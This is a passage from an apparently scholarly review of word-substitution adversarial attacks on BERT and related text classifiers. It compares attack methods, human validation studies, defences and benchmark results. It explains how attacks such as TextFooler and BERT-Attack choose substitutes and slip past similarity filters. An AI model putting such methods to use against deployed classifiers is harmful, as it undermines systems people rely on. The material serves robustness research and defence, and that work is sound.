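BERT does much better on altered texts when the attack chose the words to fool a different network. Jin and colleagues found that BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM and 90.2% of those that had fooled the CNN, close to its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. BERT can evidently cope with most near-synonyms, including many that defeat another classifier, and replacing randomly chosen words also does it much less harm. But a review has many possible replacements, and TextFooler can usually find some that BERT gets wrong. More of the failures carried over on SNLI, where BERT correctly classified 59.3% of the pairs that had fooled ESIM and 67.7% of those that had fooled InferSent.

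All of this assumes that the altered texts still deserve their original labels. Human judges mostly thought so, though later critics have disputed it.

### Attacks in which BERT proposes the words

TextFooler takes its candidates from a fixed list, regardless of the sentence, so in one of its failures it changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". A defender of the denoising argument could object that such replacements are bad English, unlike anything in the pretraining data. In 2020 two groups addressed this objection by using a masked language model to choose the replacements.

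*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the original BERT to attack classifiers fine-tuned from it. The attack ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it replaces each word with the mask symbol instead of deleting it. It then feeds the unmasked sentence to BERT and takes the model's most probable predictions at each position as candidate substitutes. BERT can make predictions at unmasked positions because its pretraining included predicting some tokens that were not masked.

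Li and colleagues left the word visible to keep the candidates closer to its meaning. If they masked "cat" in "I like the cat", nothing in the sentence would favor "cat" over "dog". Leaving words visible also saves time, because a single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. For a rare word that BERT splits into pieces, the attack combines candidates for the pieces and keeps the most probable combinations. On sentiment tasks it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT's predictions don't distinguish them from synonyms. The rest of the attack is a greedy search like TextFooler's.

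Against the smaller BERT, the two attacks compare as follows:

| Task | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under BERT-Attack | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Yelp | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| AG News | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 15.4% |
| Real or fake news | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| SNLI, second sentence | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% | 12.4% |

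BERT's own suggestions lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler's on four of the five tasks, with fewer word changes on all five. On the fake news articles, the BERT-based attack changed about ten words per article, compared with about a hundred for TextFooler. In one long negative review, the replacements included "plot" for "story", and the classifier switched to positive. The larger BERT was no more robust, and its accuracy on IMDB fell from 98.2% to 12.4%.

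The attack lowered accuracy even when it started with the words that mattered least to the classifier. On MultiNLI, another set of sentence pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% on clean text to 27.2% with that order, and to 7.9% when the attack started with the words that mattered most.

These results count against the geometric version of the denoising argument, in which an attacker pushes a text outside the region of ordinary language and the network moves it back. BERT-Attack picks replacement words to which the pretrained network assigns high probability in that position. The altered text can therefore stay inside the region and still fall on the wrong side of the fine-tuned classifier's decision boundary. Training a network to detect and correct unlikely words would not prevent this kind of failure.

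Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, designed a similar attack but masked the word, so BERT predicted replacements from the context alone. They filtered BERT's top 50 suggestions by part of speech and sentence similarity, and removed antonyms on sentiment tasks. BAE can also insert new words. Its strongest version, which both replaces and inserts words, reduced BERT's accuracy on review sentences from 85.3% to 19.2%, but only the version that just replaces words counts as a substitution attack here.

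The next table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler and under this replacement-only version of BAE, with the test sets ordered by average length. The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB sets contain only 100 single sentences each, so their figures are rough.

| Test set (average length in words) | LSTM, TextFooler | BERT, TextFooler | LSTM, BAE | BERT, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA, opinion phrases (3) | 48.5 | 36.2 | 45.7 | 43.9 |
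| TREC, types of question (8) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 37.2 |
| Amazon reviews (10) | 31.0 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 36.0 |
| Yelp reviews (12) | 28.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 31.0 |
| IMDB reviews (18) | 20.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | 46.0 |
| MR, film-review sentences (20) | 25.5 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 44.1 |
| Subj, fact or opinion (23) | 58.5 | 69.5 | 50.2 | 77.2 |

BAE did less damage than TextFooler to BERT on six of the seven datasets, but more damage to the LSTM on six and to a CNN on all seven. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BAE is weaker against BERT because the attacking model and the classifier started from the same parameters. Swapping words that BERT treats as interchangeable may not change the fine-tuned network's internal representations very much. If so, the classifier has inherited something useful from pretraining, as the denoising argument implies.

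Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. On full IMDB reviews, BERT led the LSTM by 13.3 points under TextFooler but by only 1.2 points under BERT-Attack, where the LSTM scored 10.2%. If BERT's suggestions were especially harmless to BERT, the lead should have grown. The two attacks also differ in whether they mask the word and how they filter candidates. Neither study changed only the source of the candidates, so shared parameters remain a plausible guess.

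A pattern in the table also favours the denoising argument, which should hold better for longer texts. Under TextFooler, BERT does worse than the LSTM on three-word phrases, about the same on texts of eight to twelve words, and better on texts of eighteen words or more. Its lead under BAE also tends to grow with length. SNLI fits the pattern too, since its sentences are eight words long and BERT has no advantage on them. However, the datasets differ in task as well as length, and the trend doesn't continue in longer texts. In Jin and colleagues' results, BERT led the LSTM by 8.4 points on 20-word sentences but by 4.5 on 152-word Yelp reviews.

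Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on the attack. TextFooler left BERT with 11.5% accuracy on the MR sentences in Jin and colleagues' experiments and 30.7% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) reran BAE alongside A2T, which uses the network's gradients to find important words, and their own attack, GAversary. GAversary keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most successful ones, with no limit on sentence similarity.

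| Attack | LSTM, MR | BERT, MR | LSTM, AG News | BERT, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 95.1% |
| A2T | 38.6% | 59.8% | 77.5% | 82.9% |
| BAE | 25.0% | 36.5% | 73.5% | 81.6% |
| GAversary | 7.0% | 19.5% | 62.1% | 73.2% |

BERT is again ahead in every comparison, and again loses much of its accuracy on film reviews. On news topics its accuracy stays at or above 73% under all three attacks, whereas TextFooler had reduced it to 12.5%. A news item usually names a sport, a company or a country several times, which may make its topic hard to hide. TextFooler did so by changing 22% of the words, while GAversary changed about 12%.

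### Newer encoders and better defences

RoBERTa and later encoders had far more pretraining than BERT, so any benefit from pretraining might be expected to grow. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. It reports TextFooler attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 using entire test sets instead of samples, including the 1,821 film-review sentences in the SST-2 test set. DeBERTa-v3 was pretrained mainly by replaced token detection, which means learning to identify which words in a text have been swapped.

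| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler, no defence | Under TextFooler, best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.54% | 6.59% | 43.27% |
| RoBERTa | 93.79% | 7.80% | 48.93% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.22% | 8.57% | 56.07% |

Without a defence, DeBERTa-v3, the newest of the three models, is only two points better under attack than BERT. The attack succeeds on 92.8% of BERT's correct predictions and 91.0% of DeBERTa-v3's. BGE-M3, a more recent model with five times as many parameters as BERT, also ends up at 6.59%. On a paraphrase detection dataset, the undefended scores are even lower, between 2.3% and 6.1% for the three models in the table.

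The classifiers withstand attacks better on some tasks. On SciTail, which asks whether one sentence about science follows from another, the three classifiers keep 43% to 47% accuracy without any defence. On multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, RoBERTa's accuracy falls only from 71.2% to 58.0%, though TextFooler made an average of 16 queries per question, compared with about 90 on SST-2.

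The best defence changes only the fine-tuning. Training-time temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores $z$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

With $T = 10$, the probabilities are much less extreme, so an example that the network already gets right continues to produce a noticeable loss. Training then keeps pushing the raw scores for the two labels further apart. Wang and Lin's version, TTSO++, adjusts the temperature for each example according to the entropy $H(p)$ of the predicted probabilities, which measures how uncertain the network is:

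$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so $T$ varies only between 10 and about 10.35. As expected, TTSO++ does only slightly better than a fixed temperature of 10, which gives BERT 41.63%.

The other defences help much less. Three methods train the classifier on worst-case shifts in its word vectors, and the best of them raises BERT's accuracy under attack to 10.71%. The better version of label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, reaches 15.54%. In 2019, Jin and colleagues trained BERT on TextFooler's successful examples, which raised its accuracy under attack on film-review sentences from 11.5% to 18.7%.

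Temperature scaling may work partly by hiding information from the attacker. TextFooler uses small changes in probability to guide its search. Wang and Lin cite earlier work in which extremely confident classifiers seemed robust because their probabilities hardly changed, which left the attack without that guidance. Training at a temperature of ten could have the same effect if the classifier then runs at the normal temperature, because its raw scores are so far apart. In that case, the variants that fool the classifier still exist, and a different search might find them.

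Even if the defended scores are accurate, TextFooler still overturns 41% to 53% of the defended models' correct predictions. Changing the loss during fine-tuning raised BERT's score by 37 points with the same pretraining, while switching to DeBERTa-v3, which has better pretraining, raised the undefended score by only two points.

By contrast, *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that attacks succeeded 93.75% of the time against BERT but never against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a model that generates text. The BERT figure comes from 100 film-review sentences. The classifier labelled only 48 of them correctly before the attack, no better than guessing between two labels, so it had probably not learned the task. The RoBERTa figure comes from 20 inputs to a question-answering task, attacked with BERT-Attack instead of TextFooler. The model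 already got 13 of them wrong, leaving seven to attack. Seven failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. Wang and Lin's results on 1,821 sentences are much better evidence, and in them RoBERTa does almost as badly as BERT.

For ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder released in late 2024, the nearest evidence comes from a different task. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained it on both original and altered texts to detect AI-written text. When synonyms replaced some of the words, the detector still scored 0.962 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random AI-written text above a random human one. On a more practical measure, with false alarms limited to 1% of human texts, it caught only 53.3% of the AI-written texts that had a mixture of word-level changes. These figures can't be compared with accuracy under TextFooler, but they suggest that a newer encoder still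 has trouble with changed words even after training on them.

### Generative models as classifiers

If the denoising argument is right, causal language models such as GPT-2 should be easier to fool than masked ones of the same size. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned ten models to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias, then attacked them with TextFooler and A2T. Averaged over the three tasks, TextFooler's success rate was 59% against BERT, 54% against RoBERTa and 58% against the smallest GPT-2. It was higher against two larger causal models, at 64% for Phi-2 and 71% for Gemma 2B.

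BERT shows no advantage over a causal model of similar size in these figures, but they are a weak test because each classifier had only 600 training examples for its task, and clean accuracy ranged from 65% to 83%. Turbal and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-2 and Gemma differently, freezing the original parameters and training small added matrices, so these two models' higher failure rates may have nothing to do with causal pretraining.

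Their main experiment added an earlier round of fine-tuning, on 12,000 examples from one of the other tasks. This usually made the models easier to attack. When BERT learned to detect political bias before gender bias, its clean accuracy on gender bias fell only from 76.8% to 76.5%, but TextFooler's success rate rose from 62% to 77%. The success rate rose in 92% of the training sequences for BERT and in all of them for the smaller RoBERTa. Further training on labels can apparently reduce whatever protection pretraining provides while barely changing clean accuracy.

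Most masked and causal models were also about equally vulnerable in a second comparison, on Yelp reviews. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports attack success rates of 95% to 98% against DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) and DeBERTa, and 96% to 100% against the causal models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The rate against T5 was lower, at 69% to 76%. T5 learned by restoring missing stretches of text, so this could support the denoising argument. But T5 also differs from the others in architecture, and DistilBERT got no such benefit from training on masked words.

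Larger generative models can also classify text from a prompt. Wang and Lin left them out of their benchmark because the ones they tried were less accurate than BERT on unaltered text. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 89.5% on SST-2 without any examples. These models date from 2024 and current ones are far more capable, so that result is now mainly of historical interest. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also turns models against themselves, with GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 each serving as both classifier and attacker.

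*SEP-Attack* (2026) tested a version of Llama with a transfer attack, which relies on altered texts that fool other models instead of searching at length against the target. Llama's clean accuracy was 94.2% on Yelp reviews and 81.6% on AG News, and the attack's success rates were 65.0% and 38.7%. In 2019, altered texts that fooled another network barely affected BERT on film reviews, so transfer attacks have improved much since then, and using a much larger model did not stop them.

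## The case that the attacks are unfair and BERT is sturdier than they suggest

If TextFooler's substitutions change a review's meaning, the classifier's new prediction may be correct. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups checked the substitutions, two by asking people and one by using a dictionary of synonyms. All three found that many substitutions did not preserve the meaning, and one concluded that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest.

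### Meaning and label

Attackers try to preserve a text's meaning so that its correct label stays the same, since texts with the same meaning nearly always deserve the same label. But a very small change in meaning can change the correct label, and a text can also keep its label after losing its meaning.

Jin and colleagues give an example of the latter. The first sentence of a pair is "a kid with red hat is running" and the second is "a kid is running". The second follows from the first, so the correct label is "entailment". If an attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, the correct label becomes "neutral", because the kid could be a boy. A classifier that switches to "neutral" is right, but the switch counts as a successful attack.

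Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attack attempts in full. In one, a review credits a film with "some clever bits" but finds it "still only partly satisfying". TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", and BERT switched from negative to positive. "Clever smithereens" is nonsense, but any reader can tell that the reviewer was disappointed, so BERT's new answer is wrong. In another, "a story powerful enough" became "a story pompous enough", and BERT switched to negative. That switch is defensible, because the change in meaning has arguably changed the reviewer's opinion too.

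Most of the human studies measured whether the attacks changed the meaning of the text. A change in meaning shows that an attack broke its own rules, but not that the classifier was right to change its answer.

### Asking people about the substitutions

Morris and colleagues showed paid online workers 100 successful attacks from each dataset, with the original and altered texts side by side and the differences highlighted. Ten workers rated each altered text from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 3.41 on IMDB reviews, 3.05 on Yelp reviews and 3.37 on single film-review sentences. A score of 3 meant "not sure", and Morris and colleagues required at least 4, "agree". In a separate test, workers saw a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences and correctly identified which were altered or real 69.2% of the time,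 compared with 50% for guessing.

In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues extended the criticism to four attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database of English synonym sets, and applies no further checks. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of under 80 words, then attacked 1,000 texts from each.

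Their workers judged single substitutions instead of whole texts. For each attack, five workers rated each of 100 substitutions, shown in a short fragment of the text with the changed word highlighted. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp | Average rating (1–7) | Substitutions rated above 5 |
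|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.85 | 3% |

The two attacks that use BERT to generate replacements got the lowest ratings, since a word with a quite different meaning can fit the same gap. BAE was rated lowest even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity limit of the four attacks, so that limit evidently does not reliably preserve meaning.

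Attacks usually change several words, so Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole texts had kept their meaning. They counted an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that changed exactly $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of single substitutions that the workers accepted, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,q^{i}$$

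where $N$ is the largest number of words an attack may change. With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changed words the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. Over all successful attacks, the estimate came to about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the source of their headline claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

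The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But good substitutions may also cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimate too low. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would contain only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, so 24% would be valid however many words had changed. Hauser and colleagues did not measure clustering, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

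The standard is also very strict, since one poor substitution among ten disqualifies a review even if the reviewer's opinion is as clear as before. The finding is good evidence that these attacks seldom preserve meaning as they are supposed to. But the workers never said whether a review was positive or negative, so 96% is not an estimate of how often BERT was right to change its answer.

Crowd ratings are also noisy. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning with this example and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs.

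### Where the bad synonyms come from

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the way attacks find candidates. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them all. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the matching synonym is "commend". But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, and the synonyms for that sense include "urge", so PWWS may produce "I highly urge it".

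Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 texts that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier on AG News. Of the 26,600 substitutions, 20.2% were synonyms for the right sense of the original word, 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense. The 20.2% is close to Hauser and colleagues' result for PWWS, where workers rated 13% of substitutions above 5. The studies used different standards, so their agreement makes both more believable.

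For TextFooler and the BERT-based attacks, Chiang and Lee looked at the candidates an attack could choose from. They took 30 for each word:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Other forms of the word | Antonyms | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, as in TextFooler | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
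| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. WordNet's synonym sets are small, and a word outside them can still be an acceptable replacement in a particular sentence. Chiang and Lee had no human raters to judge the large last column. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, workers accepted 24% of TextFooler's final substitutions, far more than you would expect from the first column.

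Attacks filter their candidate substitutions, but Chiang and Lee found the usual filters weak. Similarity between word vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but is much worse at separating synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong one, scoring 0.627 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The sentence similarity filter is hardly affected by meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words, its similarity to the original stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did.

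### What happens under stricter limits

If poor substitutions account for most of an attack's success, ruling them out should make the attack fail. Morris and colleagues tested this with TFAdjusted, which uses the same search as TextFooler but sets stricter limits on substitutions. Based on human ratings, they required a similarity of at least 0.90 between the old and new words (the TextFooler version they tested required only 0.5) and at least 0.98 between the old and new sentences. They also used a grammar checker to reject any change that introduced an error it could detect.

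| Dataset | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler (1–5) | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

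A more thorough search made little difference. Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's search with a genetic algorithm, the kind of search GAversary uses. On film-review sentences, the new search made about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27, but the success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. The limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success the most. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%.

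Hauser and colleagues also found that, after each substitution, TextFooler compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original. A text can therefore drift far from the original in small steps that each pass the filter. This helps explain why BERT's accuracy on IMDB barely changed when Jin and colleagues removed the filter. Comparing every version with the original sharply reduced the attack's success rate, even with the same thresholds.

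| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success rate, AG News | Success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

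BERT resists the closest substitutes much better than TextFooler's usual ones. But stricter limits also rule out acceptable substitutions. Hauser and colleagues point out that their workers accepted many changes that fall below the thresholds Morris and colleagues chose. An attack success rate of 5% to 15% therefore covers only a small part of the acceptable substitutions, and BERT's failure rate over all of them could be much higher.

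The substitutions that pass the strictest filters are often not synonyms either. Chiang and Lee found that a word's vector is more similar to the vectors of its other forms than to those of its true synonyms, so a high similarity threshold favours changes like TFAdjusted's "film" to "films". The grammar checker misses many of these changes. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. The changes are poor English, but they don't change the reviewer's opinion, so a classifier that changes its answer because of one has made a mistake.

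### Training BERT on similar substitutions

Hauser and colleagues noticed that attacks tend to insert words that are rare in BERT's fine-tuning data. On Yelp, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 4,240 times in the training set, and the median replacement occurred 19 times. On AG News, the figures were 736 and 18. They reasoned that a classifier can't be expected to handle words that hardly appear in its labelled examples, and designed a two-step defence.

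The first step adds altered copies of the training texts during fine-tuning. For each text, the procedure uses the network's gradients to find the words that matter most, up to 40% of the text. It replaces each with a random word whose vector has a similarity of at least 0.5, favouring less similar candidates because attacks do too. It then trains the network on both the original and the altered copy. Making copies this way is much faster than running a real attack on every text.

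The second step happens when the trained classifier receives a text. The procedure makes eight copies and replaces a random 40% of the words in each, excluding function words, with similar ones. It then adds up the classifier's scores for the eight copies and chooses the label with the highest total.

| TextFooler's success rate | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.0% | 90.5% |
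| With altered copies in training | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| With both steps | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets. The two steps together also kept the success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first weakened these attacks by requiring a word similarity of at least 0.5. That requirement alone cut PWWS's success rate on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4% and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%.

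The figures below 5% are for an attacker who doesn't know about the second step. TextFooler chose its words against the classifier alone, and the eight copies voted on the result afterward. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that attacking the whole system would still be hard, but they did not test it.

Even so, if random changes to a misclassified text usually restore the right answer, the texts that fool BERT are isolated exceptions among many similar ones that it classifies correctly. Replacing a random 5% of the tokens with mask symbols had a similar but weaker effect, leaving TextFooler with a success rate of 14.1% on AG News and 10.2% on Yelp against the classifier trained on altered copies.

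The first step is harder to reconcile with the denoising argument. Most ordinary English words had already appeared many times in BERT's pretraining data. If pretraining had taught BERT to discount an odd word in a familiar context, a word's rarity in the labelled examples should have mattered little, and training on substituted words should have added little robustness. Instead, that training removed about two thirds of TextFooler's successes on Yelp.

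Training on real attacks gives less consistent results. When Hauser and colleagues added TextFooler's successful examples to the training set, the attack's success rate fell to 56.2% on AG News but rose to 95.1% on Yelp. Morris and colleagues averaged over five training runs on film-review sentences and found no significant change. They suspect that the improvement Jin and colleagues reported was chance variation from a single run.

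### Is the classifier still wrong?

A defender of the attacks can concede most of this and reply that the label is what matters. Jin and colleagues mixed original and altered texts and had two native English speakers classify each one without being told which was which. The altered text received the same label as the original for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of SNLI pairs.

Taken at face value, these figures do little to support the case for BERT. If 8% of the successful attacks on film-review sentences had really changed the label, making BERT's new answers right, its accuracy under attack would be about 17.5% instead of 11.5%. The same correction for SNLI, using 15%, raises accuracy from 4.0% to about 17%.

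Here is how the human studies compare:

| Study | Raters per item | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2 | 100 film-review sentences, 100 SNLI pairs | What is the label? | Same as for the original in 92% and 85% |
| Jin and colleagues | 2 | The same texts | Is the text similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar? | 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | 10 | 100 attacks per dataset | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 3.05 to 3.41 out of 5 |
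| Hauser and colleagues | 5 | 100 substitutions per attack | Does this change preserve the meaning? | 1.85 to 3.47 out of 7 |

The critics' studies give stronger evidence on whether the substitutions preserve meaning, because they had more raters and asked a more pointed question. Morris and colleagues explain that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs, so Jin and colleagues' similarity score of 0.91 is probably too high.

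That objection doesn't apply to the labels, because the judges classified each text by itself. But the label study has other weaknesses. A result of 92 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 96%. The film-review sentences also came from attacks on the LSTM, not BERT. TextFooler changed slightly more words to fool BERT (16.7% against 14.9%), so the labels may have survived a little less often in those attacks.

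Some of the mismatches would have occurred without an attack, since people misjudge unaltered reviews too. In *TF-Attack* (2024), which introduces an attack on generative models, ten online workers correctly classified 93% of original IMDB reviews and 87% of altered ones, so the attack accounts for only six points of their 13% error rate. People can also find misleading substitutions by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), paid workers had a 49% success rate when they had to keep the sentiment and make the text sound natural.

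### Keeping only the texts that people validated

One way to settle the matter is to have people check every altered text and discard the doubtful ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English tests. The tasks include classifying the film-review sentences of SST-2, MultiNLI, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They used attacks including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, and others that introduce typing errors or rearrange sentences, as well as examples written by people.

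They generated altered texts against a BERT classifier, a RoBERTa classifier and a combination of several RoBERTas. They kept a text only if it fooled all three and, for word substitutions, changed no more than 15% of the words. Five trained online workers then classified each remaining text, and they kept only those that at least four workers gave the original label.

The paper's summary attributes the loss of around 90% of the texts to changed meanings or misled human readers. Its detailed figures tell a different story, here for film-review sentences:

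| Fate of the altered texts | Average of five word-level attacks | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool all three classifiers | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Too many words changed | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Fewer than four of five workers agreed | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Automatic filters removed more than three quarters of the texts before anyone read them. Most of the removed texts had failed to fool a second or third classifier, which is unrelated to whether their labels were still correct. The 90% figure is therefore poor evidence that the attacks are unfair.

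The workers' own labels are more informative. About 25% of TextFooler's texts reached them. They agreed on the original label for 37% of these, agreed on a different label for 21%, and failed to agree on 42%. This is much less favourable to TextFooler than Jin and colleagues' 92%, though the standards differ. On unaltered film-review sentences, these workers were right 89.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, about one unaltered text in eleven would also fail the four-out-of-five test. Texts that fool three classifiers are also more likely than others to be ones where the substitutions changed the true label.

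These figures allow a rough estimate of TextFooler's success rate with valid texts only. Its success rate on film-review sentences was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% after, but the second figure is too low because it excludes valid texts that fooled only one classifier. If the texts removed by the automatic filters had passed human review at the same 37% rate, the success rate would have been about 35%. Texts with many changed words would probably have passed less often and the others perhaps more often, so this estimate is only an indication, but it is far from both 95.4% and 9.0%.

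The benchmark then tested the large versions of other models on the remaining texts. The last two columns average over the five tasks.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | Adversarial GLUE | TextFooler texts only | BERT-Attack texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
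| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 |

Every machine-altered text in the main filtering had already fooled a BERT and a RoBERTa, so these scores don't measure accuracy under attack or show how common such failures are. The selection also biases the test against the BERT and RoBERTa in the table, which differ from the attacked ones only in details of their fine-tuning. This may explain part of DeBERTa's and ALBERT's lead. But the scores do show that validated failures carry over to models the attackers never tested. DeBERTa gets about a third of the TextFooler texts wrong, although at least four of five people agreed on the correct answer for each.

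ELECTRA's result fits the denoising argument poorly. Like DeBERTa-v3, it learned by replaced token detection, so its pretraining resembles an attack more closely than BERT's does. But it averages only one point higher than BERT on TextFooler's texts, even though those texts were not selected to fool ELECTRA. Unusually low scores on two of the inference tasks do reduce its average, and on film-review sentences it equals RoBERTa, at about 58.5%.

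Special training methods helped little. Of the three tried on RoBERTa, SMART worked best, raising the score from 50.2 to 53.7, but it lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3. The highest score on the official AdvGLUE leaderboard is 65.5, from a model that the Chinese institute CASIA submitted in July 2022. CreAT, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is second with 62.5, and the original DeBERTa entry is still third. The organisers published the test set in January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on the answers.

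Researchers have since used the benchmark mainly on generative models. *DecodingTrust* (2023) included it in an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on a collection that includes 576 of the benchmark's examples, and identified the MultiNLI examples as a weakness of OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but the result shows that a far larger model could still do poorly on validated examples built to fool BERT and RoBERTa four years earlier, in 2021.

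## Is the advantage due to pretraining, to the masking objective or to the architecture?

When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on full IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 13.6% and the LSTM's to 0.3%. This 13-point gap is a good part of the evidence for the denoising argument, but the two networks differ in more than BERT's training to restore masked words.

BERT is much larger than the LSTM, with 110 million parameters even in its smaller version. It is also a Transformer, which uses self-attention to compute each word's vector directly from the vectors of all the words, whereas an LSTM reads the words in order. The LSTM's word vectors were trained on more text than BERT was, but pretraining set all of BERT's parameters and only the LSTM's input vectors. BERT was also more accurate on unaltered text, by more than five points on film-review sentences. A more accurate classifier probably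 gets many texts right by a wider margin, which an attacker has to overcome.

Any of these differences could produce the 13-point advantage. Researchers have tested self-attention models without pretraining, and have compared Transformers pretrained to predict masked words with Transformers pretrained to predict the next word. Most of these comparisons also change something else.

### A small BERT without pretraining

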